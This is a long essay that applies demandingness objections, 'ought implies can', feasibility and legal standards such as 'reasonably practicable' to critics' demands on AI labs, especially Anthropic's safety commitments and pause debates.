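# Demandingness objections and the perfectionism charge against critics of AI labs

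## The two complaints, and how to write a demand down before judging it

Critics of AI companies often ask them to publish a document, let outsiders test a model, tighten security, or stop training more powerful systems. The companies and their defenders often reply that the critic asks too much or wants perfection. Philosophers call the first complaint the demandingness objection, and they have mostly debated it as a question about how much morality can require of individual people. In practice, defenders mix these complaints with each other and with the claims that the company cannot do what the critic asks and that doing it would achieve nothing unless every competitor did it too.

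An exchange from the summer of 2024 illustrates most of this. Zach Stein-Perlman, who was running one project to help AI labs improve and another to hold them accountable, posted a list of requests called *Asks for Anthropic* on the forum LessWrong. Ask 3 was for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to let outside auditors examine its models before release and publish their findings. He suggested METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and the British and American governments' AI safety institutes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, replied that many of the asks were "unimplementable". He wrote that there were no auditors or audit standards for AI safety, and that "the thing you're asking for just doesn't exist yet".

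Both men could be right, because they were describing different things. Stein-Perlman wanted access for three bodies that already existed, and he noted that Anthropic had given the British institute some access before it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Hatfield-Dodds was describing an established profession with agreed standards, and he asked how a company should choose among "dozens of organizations" that wanted the job. Some of his other questions also apply to the narrower request, such as whether the testers' access would meet the company's security bar and who decides what they may publish. But those questions concern terms and costs, and a company can settle terms. By the autumn of 2026 Anthropic had invited METR's researchers to review internal data and interview staff, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press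 story.

### Why these companies attract demands

A safety-motivated lab is a company that builds frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, and justifies doing so on the grounds that it improves safety. Anthropic is the main example. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, the company grants that AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history and describes building it anyway as "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others.

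The same reasoning appears in a case that Bernard Williams published in 1973, which Thomas Hurka retells in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*. George, a chemist with strong objections to chemical and biological weapons, is under pressure to take a job at a laboratory that develops them. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take it; if he accepts, he can slow the work down. Williams thought it absurd to require George to accept. A safety-motivated lab has taken the equivalent job, and its critics may fairly ask whether it is in fact slowing the work down, as anyone would ask George after a few years.

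Unlike a company that sells office software, a safety-motivated lab has to defend its existence in this way. Its defence holds only if others would build the technology anyway, the lab's presence makes the outcome safer, and the lab behaves more carefully than whoever would replace it. Much criticism amounts to asking the lab to keep those conditions true. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts one such condition. He believes AI can be built safely, and wrote in November 2026 that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

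Anthropic also claims to change its rivals by example, a strategy it calls the race to the top. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei on one way this works. When a recruit joins because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. If that is how standards spread, a request to Anthropic is in part a request to the whole industry. Anthropic's reputation also draws criticism. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared in November 2026, complains that the company "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and uses that image to advance commercial and political ambitions.

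Critics can make more demands of such a lab than of its competitors without holding it to a stricter standard. Stein-Perlman called Anthropic the best frontier lab on safety and wrote to it because he thought it was the most likely to listen. Many of his asks include the words "like all labs", and he said that a list for any other company would include most of the same items "plus lots more".

### Four replies and the evidence each one needs

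A defender who says that the lab cannot comply relies on the principle that "ought implies can", which means that an agent has a duty to do only what it is able to do. Philosophers disagree about how widely the principle applies, but whether the lab is able to comply depends on whether the technique or institution exists and whether the lab has the people and money, or could get them by the date in question. It does not depend on what competitors are doing.

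A futility claim is the claim that an act is possible but would achieve nothing, or do harm, unless others act too. Anthropic made one in June 2026. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reports that the company wanted developers to establish some way to slow down or pause, but warned that unilateral slowdowns, which a company makes whatever its competitors do, could backfire if less cautious developers carried on. Anyone who argues this way has granted that the lab can slow down, and needs evidence about how far behind its competitors are, how they would respond, and whether any would follow.

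The demandingness objection also assumes that the agent could meet the requirement. The objection is that the requirement is mistaken because meeting it would take too great a sacrifice from the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry counts only losses that fall on the agent who has the duty. So if Anthropic would lose revenue or its place at the frontier by pausing, a defender can raise a demandingness objection. If a pause would delay useful medicines, the loss falls on patients, and a defender who cites it is arguing that the demand would have bad effects on the world. That may be a good argument, but it needs evidence about medicines, whereas the demandingness objection needs evidence from the company's accounts and a moral argument that the sacrifice is too large to require.

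The perfectionism charge is about the critic rather than the lab. The critic is accused of holding the lab to a standard nobody could meet. (Perfectionism in moral philosophy is an unrelated theory of the good life.) The alleged error is what economists named the nirvana fallacy, which is rejecting a real option because it falls short of an unavailable ideal. The way to test the charge is to check whether the critic's own words identify an achievable course of action that the critic would have accepted. Amodei's remark that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero", which thezvi quotes, is true, but it is an adequate reply only to a critic who asked for zero risk.

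Besides these four there is ordinary disagreement, where the defender thinks the demand is a bad idea and would refuse it even if it were easy to meet. Hatfield-Dodds's comment grouped several kinds of reply under the word "unimplementable". When he wrote that safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) were a research area less than a year old, with no best practice to adopt, he was making a claim about ability. When he wrote that better communication is "yet another demand on heavily loaded people and teams", he was objecting to the extra work. He answered the request to publish how much computing power went into each model by saying that he strongly supported secrecy and had never seen a compelling argument for disclosure. That is disagreement with the request, not a claim that it couldn't be implemented. His general answer, that the company had usually considered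 doing more of a thing and judged the current amount the best available tradeoff, is also disagreement.

Amodei wrote in his essay of 30 November 2026 that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", in a passage that WPXI reproduces. He also announced in the essay a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. He gave three reasons against stopping or pausing, which were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. The first is at least the start of a futility claim, the second is a reason to think a pause undesirable, and the third denies the critics' premise. None of them supports the claim that Anthropic is unable to stop, and Amodei's promise to stop if he changed his mind implies that it is able to.

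A more generous reading is possible, because "AI development" doesn't specify who would pause. A pause by every developer on earth may well be infeasible in the sense that no one can bring it about. Thezvi takes Amodei to mean a pause by Anthropic, or by the United States without China, and asks him to say outright whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included all relevant parties. The claim that a pause is infeasible is neither right nor wrong until someone says who is supposed to pause.

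### Five fields

A demand is a claim that a named agent ought to do a stated thing by a stated time. Before judging any reply to a demand, it helps to write the demand down under five headings:

1. Who must act?
2. What must they do?
3. By when?
4. What else would satisfy the demand?
5. Is the critic stating a requirement, giving a grade, or assigning blame?

People skip the last two most often. The fourth matters because many demands are disjunctive, meaning that the agent can meet them in more than one way. "Have the safeguards in place or stop" is impossible only if both halves are. Anthropic once placed a demand of this kind on itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a policy on catastrophic risk first published in September 2023, committed it to pause development if adequate safety measures were not in place. The company dropped its commitment to pause independently when it rewrote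 the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* lists this change among the critics' grievances.

The fifth heading distinguishes requirements, which set out what an agent must do, from grades, which place its conduct on a scale, and blame, which holds it responsible for falling short. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes philosophers who separate wrongness from blame, since someone may act wrongly without having been able to know it. An agent can also be graded above the alternatives and still fail to meet a requirement. In the earlier post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi wrote that one can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". One commenter on Stein-Perlman's list agreed that Anthropic was the best frontier lab on safety, but put the chance that it would directly cause an existential catastrophe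 at perhaps 2 to 5 per cent and called that figure "wildly high in an absolute sense". Replying that other labs are worse only repeats what such a critic has already said.

Here are the five fields for three demands, from smallest to largest. The first two come from Stein-Perlman's list. The largest comes from a commenter on the list who rejected comparing Anthropic with more reckless companies, and asked whether people could simply request that the company "not build machines that might kill everyone", or that it first show it was "pretty sure" they would not.

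| | Bug bounty (ask 13) | Security (ask 5a) | Stop, or show it is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Anthropic | Anthropic, "like all labs" | Anthropic |
| What | Pay outsiders who find flaws in its models, as it had committed to do | Protect model weights and code at RAND's level SL4 | Not build AI that might kill everyone |
| By when | No date, but the commitment was over a year old | When its models reach ASL-3 | Before building it |
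| What else would do | A similar scheme, or an account of its plans | Lesser improvements in security | Showing first that it is "pretty sure" this will not happen |
| Requirement, grade or blame | Requirement, resting on a promise | An ideal, with a more modest requirement behind it | Requirement, put as a request |

The bug bounty is the easy case, because none of the four replies works against it. The company had promised a bounty, Stein-Perlman would have accepted a statement of plans instead, and he later marked the item "Done!".

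The security demand concerns model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them has the model. RAND, an American research organisation, has published a scheme of security levels for protecting them. The highest, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers, and SL4 is one step below it. ASL-3 is a tier in Anthropic's own policy, at which more dangerous capabilities call for stronger safeguards. Stein-Perlman wrote that Anthropic should "ideally" reach SL4 at that point, but in the next sentence he said that he thought this unrealistic and that lesser improvements would also be good. A defender who quoted only the first sentence could accuse him of perfectionism. With the fourth field filled in, the charge fails, because he had already conceded that SL4 was unrealistic and still thought the company could and should improve its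 security by spending more.

The demand to stop is in some ways the best specified, though it looks the most extreme. A company can meet it either by showing safety in advance or by not building. The first option may have been out of reach in 2024, if Hatfield-Dodds was right about the immaturity of safety cases. The demand would still have been possible to meet, since a company can always decline to build something. Objections to the second option have to argue that abstaining would be futile, ruinous, or a mistake. The commenter also did not ask for certainty. "Pretty sure" is a standard short of perfection, but it is vague, and a careful critic would put a number on it.

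Another commenter in the same thread described what would have partly satisfied him without the company stopping at all. Anthropic could state publicly that neither it nor anyone else had a credible plan for building such systems safely, keep pace with the leading labs in case that helped at the margin, and call for the whole industry to stop, itself included. He wrote that he would still have distrusted the company, but that its conduct would have been "plausibly consistent with doing good". One company can do this alone, and it is a much smaller sacrifice than closing down.

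### What goes wrong when the fields are empty

If a critic doesn't say what the lab should do, the lab has nothing to answer. Several of Stein-Perlman's items have this fault, as he partly admits. Under ask 19, he suggests that Anthropic could improve its tests for dangerous capabilities with little effort, but he leaves the specific recommendations to be determined. Under ask 4, he wants the company to stop opposing good policy, but concedes that he finds it hard to say precisely what he would count as unreasonable. Hatfield-Dodds rightly replied to such items that "do more X" is not a useful thing to tell people who have already thought about how much X to do. A company cannot comply with such a request or prove that it has complied, and the critic can remain dissatisfied whatever the company does.

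Some criticism contains no demand. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, announced the MisAnthropic statement in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The signatories accuse the company of racing to build what it warns against and of quietly weakening its safety pledges, and they conclude that "we must reject" its attempt to amass power. The "we" is the public. The signatories don't ask Anthropic to do anything, so it could dispute every charge but could not sensibly call the statement unrealistic. The mix of signatories may explain why there is no demand. Mint notes that they include both advocates of slower development and supporters of faster progress, and those two groups would struggle to agree on what the company should do next. An exchange in October 2026 was similar. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate,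 listed nine examples of conduct that he thought were hard to reconcile with Anthropic's safety claims, including compute deals worth $500 billion and the rewritten RSP, and Amodei replied with a list of costly things the company had done for safety. As thezvi reports them, both lists are evidence for grading the company, and neither settles what it must now do.

Gaps in a demand also help the defender, who can fill them with something larger or different and answer that instead. A deflection is a reply that avoids a feasible demand, either in this way or by claiming that the lab can't do something it is only unwilling to do. A reply can be a deflection whether or not anyone intended it, and Hatfield-Dodds seems to have given an unintentional one. In ask 17, Stein-Perlman wanted Anthropic, at the least, to describe a plausible worst outcome from AI and state how likely it thought that outcome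 was. Hatfield-Dodds replied that the company had arguably covered this already, and cited a clause of the RSP that forbids customers to generate content that could threaten humanity's existence. This left the request unanswered, because the clause gives no estimate of probability, and the company could easily have published one. Haste is enough to explain this, since he was offering "quick examples" in a forum comment.

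Critics do the same thing to companies. In that thread Adam Scholl described Anthropic's safety plan as "periodic vibe checks" to see whether its staff felt uneasy yet, and another commenter called this an obvious straw man. Scholl granted that it was probably a mistake to summarize the whole RSP in one sentence, then gave a longer version. He wrote that Anthropic's testers look for distant signs of dangerous behaviour instead of measuring the behaviour itself, and that the policy's planned responses are so heavily hedged that they barely constrain the company. Anthropic could address the hedging by stating, before the next round of tests, which result would trigger which response.

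## Is the demand impossible? What "ought implies can" excuses

Philosophers usually credit the principle that ought implies can to Immanuel Kant. Buckwalter and Turri (2015), in *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, quote one of his versions, "Duty commands nothing but what we can do", and trace support for the idea back at least as far as Cicero. Most moral philosophers accept it in some form. Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'*, reject it, but state it clearly, as a claim about every agent and every act. With O for "it is obligatory that" and ◇ for "it is possible that", the principle is:

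O(A) → ◇A

Anyone who accepts this must also accept its contrapositive, which swaps the two halves and negates both:

¬◇A → ¬O(A)

People who plead inability use "ought implies can" to argue that if an act is impossible, it isn't obligatory. Kant also argued in the other direction, that since the moral law commands us to become better people, we must be capable of it. Both inferences are valid, so the principle can't settle a dispute between a critic who is sure that a lab ought to do something and a lab that is sure it can't. Somebody has to find out separately what the lab is able to do.

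Cohen (2017), in *An Analysis of Recent Empirical Data on 'Ought' Implies 'Can'*, defends the principle with two refinements. He specifies a time, so that an agent who ought to do something at a given moment must be able to do it then. He also limits the principle to objective obligations, which depend on the facts whether or not the agent knows them. Subjective obligations depend on the agent's evidence, and people can have good evidence that they are able to do something when they aren't. A lab might, for example, not bother to buy well-regarded security hardware, then learn that a hidden flaw would have made the hardware fail. The lab could never have met its security target, but at the time it had every reason to try and no reason to think that trying was hopeless.

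One argument for the principle that "ought" implies "can" is that it would explain why nobody can rationally deliberate about whether to do something they know to be impossible. *Ought-Implies-Can in Context* (2024) presents this argument with a passage from the philosopher R. M. Hare. Bart Streumer has defended the principle with several arguments, including one from deliberation, but Henne, Semler and colleagues (2019) reply in *Against Some Recent Arguments for 'Ought' Implies 'Can'* that none of his arguments supports it. Another common argument is that it would be unfair to blame people for failing to do what they couldn't do. Henne, Chituc and colleagues think this confuses duty with blame. They add that people do blame someone for failing to do the impossible when the inability is that person's own fault.

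### Five senses of "can"

How much "ought implies can" excuses depends on what "can" means. *Determinism, "Ought" Implies "Can" and Moral Obligation* sets out a definition by the philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji. On his most moderate version, an agent ought to do something only if they have the opportunity, the physical and psychological ability to do it, and some control over whether it gets done. Haji adds that ability may also require know-how and motivation.

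Suppose critics ask a hypothetical lab to protect its model weights well enough to keep out a skilled criminal gang by the end of the year, and the lab replies that it can't. It might mean that the demand contradicts itself, as it would if the critics also wanted the lab to publish the weights. Or it might mean that the demand is physically impossible. Spies can sometimes work out what a computer is doing from the heat and radio signals it gives off, but if critics demanded computers that give off no heat, no engineer could build them. In both cases the lab has a complete and permanent excuse, and the critics should revise the demand or drop it.

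More often the lab would mean that it lacks the skill or the resources. Perhaps nobody on the staff has built an isolated network, or the security budget is too small. This excuse holds only until the lab could have hired someone or found the money, so whether it is valid depends on the deadline. A lab can also have the skill and the money but no opportunity. If the critics want outsiders to test a model before its release and the model came out last week, the lab can no longer comply.

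The remaining possibility is that the lab's managers know what the work involves and can pay for it, but can't bring themselves to delay a product to do it.

### Unwillingness and degrees of feasibility

The political philosopher David Estlund argues in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011) that people are ordinarily still required to do things they can't bring themselves to do. He imagines a man who dumps his household rubbish by the side of the road and says he is too selfish to bring himself to stop. Nobody would accept this excuse. If selfishness removed duties, the most selfish people would have the fewest. On Estlund's test, a person is able to do something if they would tend to succeed when they tried and didn't give up. The man would easily succeed, so he is able to stop.

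The test has a well-known weakness. A woman in a coma might raise her arm if she tried, but she can't try, so it seems wrong to call her able. Phobias and compulsions are harder to classify, because the person may be trying to act and failing. Estlund can allow that some of these conditions excuse people, since his argument is about ordinary selfishness. The coma case doesn't apply to a company whose directors can meet and vote, because such a company can try.

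Companies raise a problem that individuals don't, because "we can't bring ourselves to do it" may describe a disagreement between colleagues. Whether the excuse works then depends on whom the critic's demand names. If a head of security wants to isolate the network and her chief executive refuses, she can't isolate it, and a critic who blames her has picked the wrong person. The company still can, because the chief executive has the authority to order it.

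Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility* (2012), distinguish between obstacles that rule something out and obstacles that only make it less likely. Logic and the laws of nature are hard constraints, which rule things out. Money, institutions and habits are soft constraints, and people can often loosen them over time. Feasibility is therefore partly a yes-or-no matter and partly a matter of degree. If no hard constraint stands in the way, the degree is the probability that the agent succeeds, given that the agent tries:

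feasibility = P(success | the agent tries)

Suppose the hypothetical lab's engineers estimate that it has a 10 per cent chance of meeting the security target if it keeps releasing models at full speed, because each release takes people away from the security work and gives intruders new ways in. They put the chance at 80 per cent if the lab halts releases until the work is finished. A spokesman who calls the target unrealistic is relying on the 10 per cent estimate. But what the lab can do depends on the best plan available to it, which gives an 80 per cent chance. The spokesman's claim is true only of meeting the target while also keeping up the pace of releases, a condition that the lab added and its critics never asked for.

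A forecast gives yet another number. If outsiders think there is only a 5 per cent chance that the lab will halt releases, they should put its chance of meeting the target at 13.5 per cent (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1). This forecast may be excellent, but it is a poor measure of what the lab can do, because it is low mainly as a result of what the managers are likely to choose.

No specific chance of success marks where ability begins. Even a 10 per cent chance doesn't excuse the lab from trying if the stakes are high enough. But the odds do affect how critics should treat failure. A lab that halts releases and does everything its engineers recommend will still miss the target one time in five, and it would be unfair to treat that as a refusal. The lab might also object that halting releases is too much to ask, but that is a demandingness objection rather than a claim of inability.

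Soft constraints also affect what an agent ought to do beforehand. If the lab has too few security engineers to meet the target this year, it may have a duty to recruit them now so that it can meet the target next year. Gilabert calls this a dynamic duty.

### When there are two ways to comply

Now suppose the critics ask the lab to meet the target by the end of the year or else stop training more capable models. Let A stand for meeting the target and B for stopping. If the lab ought to do A or B, and A is impossible, then the lab ought to do B:

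O(A ∨ B), ¬◇A ⊢ O(B)

This is because every possible future in which the lab does what it ought to do includes A or B. A is impossible, so all of those futures include B.

So if the lab proved that it couldn't meet the target, it would also prove that it has to stop. It can avoid this conclusion by showing that it can't stop either, which is hard to do, or by denying that it ever had a duty to meet the target or stop. It might say that it accepted the choice only because it expected to meet the target, and that the choice is now just an order to stop. That could be a reasonable complaint about the terms of a bargain, but the lab would have to support it with an argument about what it agreed to and whether the terms still make sense, not just with its inability to meet the target.

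Critics can misuse this logic as well. In 1941 the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross noticed an oddity in the standard logic of obligation, where "you ought to post this letter" entails "you ought to post this letter or burn it". It would be absurd to conclude that someone who finds the post office shut ought to burn the letter. If ought implies can, that conclusion doesn't follow, because the duty to post the letter lapses once posting it is impossible, and so does any either-or duty derived from it. In the same way, a critic can't take a demand for better security, add "or close the company", and conclude when the security proves impossible that the company must close. The alternative needs its own support, such as a promise the company made or an argument that training without the security would be too dangerous.

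The more demands critics combine, the more likely it is that meeting all of them is impossible. Buckwalter and Turri used a story about Jessica, a lifeguard who sees two swimmers drowning too far apart for her to reach both. She can save one, and she does. Her inability to save both excuses her from doing so, but it wouldn't excuse her for staying on the beach. Similarly, if critics ask a lab to finish ten reforms by June and it has the staff for only six, it is excused from finishing all ten, but if it hasn't started on six, it still has to explain why.

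### The best a lab can do, or the best it will do

In *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter ask whether Professor Procrastinate should accept an editor's invitation to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time, so the best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it, although nothing would prevent him from writing it. That would be the worst outcome, because the editor could have found someone else.

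Jackson and Pargetter say that the professor should decline, because what would actually happen if he declined is better than what would happen if he accepted. Philosophers call this view actualism. Possibilists say that he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. They object that actualists let the professor escape a duty through his own laziness. Jackson and Pargetter reply that he still ought to accept and write the review, but they deny that it follows that he ought to accept. Possibilists find it very strange to say that someone ought to do two things together but ought not to do one of them.

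A lab might be in the professor's position. Suppose it is deciding whether to promise to halt training if a test finds a dangerous capability. The best outcome is that it makes the promise and keeps it. The second best is that it makes no promise and a regulator sets up its own tests. But if the lab promised, it would give in to competitive pressure when a test found the capability, and the regulator, having relied on the promise, would have no tests of its own.

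A possibilist critic would demand that the lab make the promise and keep it, so that the lab can't lower the standard by being unreliable. An actualist critic would ask the lab not to make the promise and to tell the regulator so, which avoids the worst outcome, a broken promise. A critic choosing what to ask for now has good reason to consider what the lab will really do, because being right about what it should have done does little for people harmed by a broken promise. A critic grading the lab or assigning blame should consider what the lab could have done, because otherwise it would be judged less harshly for being weak.

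An outsider can treat a lab's future weakness as a fact to plan around, but the lab's directors would be the ones breaking the promise, so "we would only break it" is an odd excuse for them to offer. They may also be able to guard against that now, for example by giving an outside body the power to halt training. If they can, the best outcome is available again, and actualists and possibilists would both ask for it.

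### Inability of the agent's own making

In 1984 the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong challenged the principle that "ought implies can" with cases in which people make themselves unable to keep a promise. Henne, Chituc and colleagues describe one in which Adams promises to meet Brown for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away. He decides he doesn't want to go, so he stays at home until 11.45, when it is too late to arrive on time. If the principle holds, Adams has freed himself from the duty to be there at noon by staying at home.

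Sinnott-Armstrong thought that Adams still ought to meet Brown. In his view, "ought" only conversationally implies "can". There is usually no point in telling people to do what they can't, so a listener normally assumes that the speaker thinks they can. But this assumption fails when the speaker has a purpose other than telling someone what to do, such as complaining.

Defenders of the principle reply that Adams's duties change over time. At 11.30 he could still leave, and he ought to have left. He broke his duty then, and he is to blame for everything that followed. Defenders needn't add that at 11.45 he ought to do something impossible. By then he has other duties, such as ringing Brown to apologise and getting there late if Brown still wants lunch.

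Suppose a lab dismisses its security team in January to pay for a new product, and announces in June that it can't meet its year-end target. Sinnott-Armstrong would say it still ought to meet the target. A defender of "ought implies can" would say it did wrong in January, when it had a choice. Both would agree that the lab is at fault, and could ask it to rehire the team and report the shortfall. So a lab that pleads inability ought to say when and how it became unable, because critics can fairly hold it responsible for its own earlier decisions if they caused the inability.

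Turri's *How "ought" exceeds but implies "can"* suggests that both sides could be partly right. People use "ought" to describe duties, including ones that exceed someone's ability. They also use it to encourage people to act, which isn't worthwhile when the act is impossible. On this view, a critic could correctly say in June that the lab ought to meet the target, yet see no use in urging it to. *Ought-Implies-Can in Context* similarly treats the principle as true in some contexts and false in others.

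### Experiments on ordinary judgment

Philosophers who defend "ought implies can" often say that it is part of what "ought" ordinarily means. If so, competent speakers who know that someone can't do a thing should deny that the person ought to do it. Buckwalter and Turri ran eight experiments to test this, with about 40 Americans recruited online for each version of each story. In the first, 80 participants read that Walter had promised to pick up Brown from the airport but couldn't. For half, the reason was a serious car accident, and for the other half it was clinical depression. They chose among four statements combining "obligated" or "not obligated" with "able" or "not able". In the car accident version, 80 per cent chose the statement that Walter was obligated but not physically able.

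Participants responded similarly to other stories. When 81 participants read about a man who couldn't save a drowning girl, 95 per cent of those who learned that his legs had been paralysed since birth said he ought to save her but was unable to. In the last experiment, with 79 participants, judgements of obligation and blame differed. In one group, 85 per cent said Walter was obligated but unable, while 97 per cent of the other group said he was unable and not blameworthy. Buckwalter and Turri concluded that "ought implies can" conflicts with common sense, but that "blame implies can" may be part of it.

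In *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions* (2016), Chituc and colleagues studied how people judge obligations that someone has made himself unable to meet. In the first of three experiments, participants read the story in which Adams stays at home and a version in which he leaves on time but his car breaks down. They rated, from −50 to 50, how strongly they agreed that at 11.45 it was still true that Adams ought to meet Brown at noon. Sixty-eight per cent disagreed when the car had broken down, while 60 per cent agreed when Adams had chosen to stay at home. The Duke Chronicle's *Researchers question Kant's 'ought implies can' principle* (2016) reports 79 participants but doesn't specify the experiment.

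The second experiment had 195 participants, according to Cohen. They read only about a breakdown, and their judgments about what Adams ought to do correlated with how much they blamed him but not with whether they thought he could get there. However, they were told that Adams can't get there, so most rated his ability low, and a correlation is hard to detect when ratings barely vary. The third experiment varied whether the agent was at fault and whether the duty was moral. Participants tended to say that the agent ought to do the impossible only when both were true.

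Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017), in *Does ought imply can?*, suspected that Buckwalter and Turri's participants had chosen "obligated, but not able" to summarise the story, in which Walter first had an obligation and then became unable to fulfil it. The first of their six studies had 123 participants. With the original wording, 88 per cent chose "obligated, but not able". Reversing the order of the two clauses reduced this to 47.5 per cent. When the options said that Walter was obligated "even if" he was unable, or not obligated "because" he was unable, only 5 per cent said he was obligated. In a second study, with 43 people, the researchers repeated the original question and then asked those who had chosen "obligated, but not able" whether they meant that Walter was still obligated after the accident. Of the 31 whose answers counted, 23 said no.

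The other four studies used Buckwalter and Turri's stories, with small changes, and asked more directly whether the duty remained.

| Story | "Obligated, but unable" in Buckwalter and Turri | "Still obligated" in Kurthy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Walter's promise and car accident | 80% | 1 of 127 people |
| Playground worker who sees broken glass and is suddenly paralysed | 88% or 98%, depending on the wording | 14% of 86 people |
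| Lifeguard who can't reach both swimmers | 93% | 21% of 42 people |
| Bystander suddenly paralysed as a child drowns | 88% | 27% of 41 people |

The words "even if" and "because" might have pushed people towards the answer the researchers expected. Kurthy and colleagues checked this by leaving those clauses out for half of the people who read about the playground worker. It made almost no difference. Without the clauses, 84 per cent said the duty had gone, compared with 88 per cent with them. But their case has a gap, because they did not repeat the story about the man paralysed since birth. He was never able to save the girl, so participants who said he ought to save her can't have been remembering a time when he could. They may still have been looking for the best summary of the story, but nobody has shown that from these results.

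Kurthy and colleagues also left out self-inflicted inability, the case that troubled Sinnott-Armstrong. In a study that Cohen describes, Michael Hannon reran the story of Adams staying at home. This time 70 per cent agreed that at 11.45 Adams ought to meet Brown at noon. When Hannon asked what people meant, 58 per cent of those who had agreed chose the explanation that Adams ought to have met Brown and should have left earlier. So at most about 29 per cent of all participants can have meant that he had a duty to do what was now impossible.

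Kyle Thompson interviewed participants about a similar story, in which a man dawdles at home until he can't reach a cinema on time. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *Qualitative Research Reveals a Potentially Huge Problem for Standard Methods*, reports that Thompson got the same numerical ratings as the earlier researchers, but that almost 90 per cent of his participants accepted the principle when they explained their answers. Some had meant that the man ought to try, and others that he should have left earlier. Schwitzgebel supervised Thompson's doctorate, so he is not a neutral reporter. Joanna Demaree-Cotton, commenting on his post, pointed out that misread questions are less of a problem when researchers compare two versions of a story. This helps Chituc and colleagues, because their participants were much more willing to say "ought" about a man who had stayed at home on purpose than about one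 whose car had broken down, whatever they meant by the word.

These surveys show how people are likely to judge a lab that says it was unable to do something, but they can't show whether the principle is true, since most people could be wrong about morality. If the inability wasn't the lab's fault, most people won't blame it, and on the better-worded questions most say that the duty has gone. If the lab brought the inability on itself, they will hold that against it. They may also expect it to do something else instead. Of the 127 people who answered Kurthy and colleagues' question about Walter's promise, only one said that Walter was still obligated to go to the airport, and that person explained that Walter should let Brown know and send someone in his place.

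## How courts and regulators test a claim that something cannot be done

Mine owners, textile manufacturers and carmakers have often told governments that a safety rule is impossible to meet. A judge who hears such a claim has to uphold the rule or strike it down, and an inspector has to decide whether to issue a fine, so distinguishing the different senses of "can" isn't enough. Courts and regulators have therefore had to settle what counts as impossible and who has to prove it.

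### "Capable of being done"

Breathing cotton dust causes byssinosis, or brown lung. In the 1970s at least 35,000 current and retired American mill workers, about 1 in 12, had its most disabling form. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limited the dust in mill air, and the industry sued. The statute required OSHA to choose the standard that best protected workers' health "to the extent feasible". The industry argued that OSHA also had to show a reasonable relationship between the rule's benefits and its costs.

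In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), five of the eight participating U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected that argument. They used the dictionary definition of "feasible", "capable of being done". They reasoned that Congress had already put workers' health above every consideration except those that made protecting it unachievable, so OSHA had no authority to strike a different balance.

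OSHA still took real technical limits into account. It allowed 200 micrograms of dust per cubic metre of air in yarn-making, and expected 13 per cent of yarn workers to still get at least the mildest grade of the disease. The unions wanted 100 micrograms, but OSHA refused because it thought the industry lacked the technology. In weaving it accepted 750 micrograms, partly because it doubted that dust controls there would work even if the mills spent huge sums on them.

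The rule also had to be economically feasible for the industry as a whole. OSHA put the total cost at $656.5 million and expected some marginal firms to close, but found that the industry would stay profitable and competitive in the long run. The justices thought that was enough. They left open whether a rule that did threaten the industry's long-term profitability could be feasible.

OSHA had the burden of proof and had to support its findings with "substantial evidence", meaning evidence that a reasonable person could accept as adequate, even if another reasonable person might draw the opposite conclusion. OSHA's contractor estimated that the dust-control equipment would cost $1.1 billion, while the industry's experts estimated $543 million. OSHA used the industry's figure and argued that even this was probably too high, since some mills already met the new limits and others were replacing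 old machines anyway. At one large company, Burlington Industries, 28 per cent of work areas were already below 200 micrograms.

The industry correctly objected that the $543 million was the cost of meeting looser limits than the ones OSHA had adopted. But OSHA lacked an estimate for the tighter limits partly because the industry's own expert, Hovan Hocutt, had judged them technologically impractical for several operations and had declined to estimate their cost. When questioned about his figures, he said that his sources were confidential and that "I can't substantiate it in any manner." The industry later handed over survey data, but OSHA said the data lacked the details needed to correct the estimate. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted OSHA's rough figure because the agency could not get the information for a better one. By then the industry had dropped its claim that the technology did not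 exist.

### A gross disproportion between cost and risk

British law allows a comparison of costs and benefits but weights it towards safety. In the leading case, the side of an underground road collapsed and killed a miner named Edwards, and his widow sued the National Coal Board. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a summary of the case, explains that the Coal Mines Act 1911 gave mine owners an absolute duty to make the roof and sides of every underground road secure. An owner who failed could escape liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to avoid the breach.

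In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, Lord Justice Asquith explained that "reasonably practicable" requires a mine owner to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner is excused only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. Asquith added that the owner must make this comparison before the accident, not for the first time in court.

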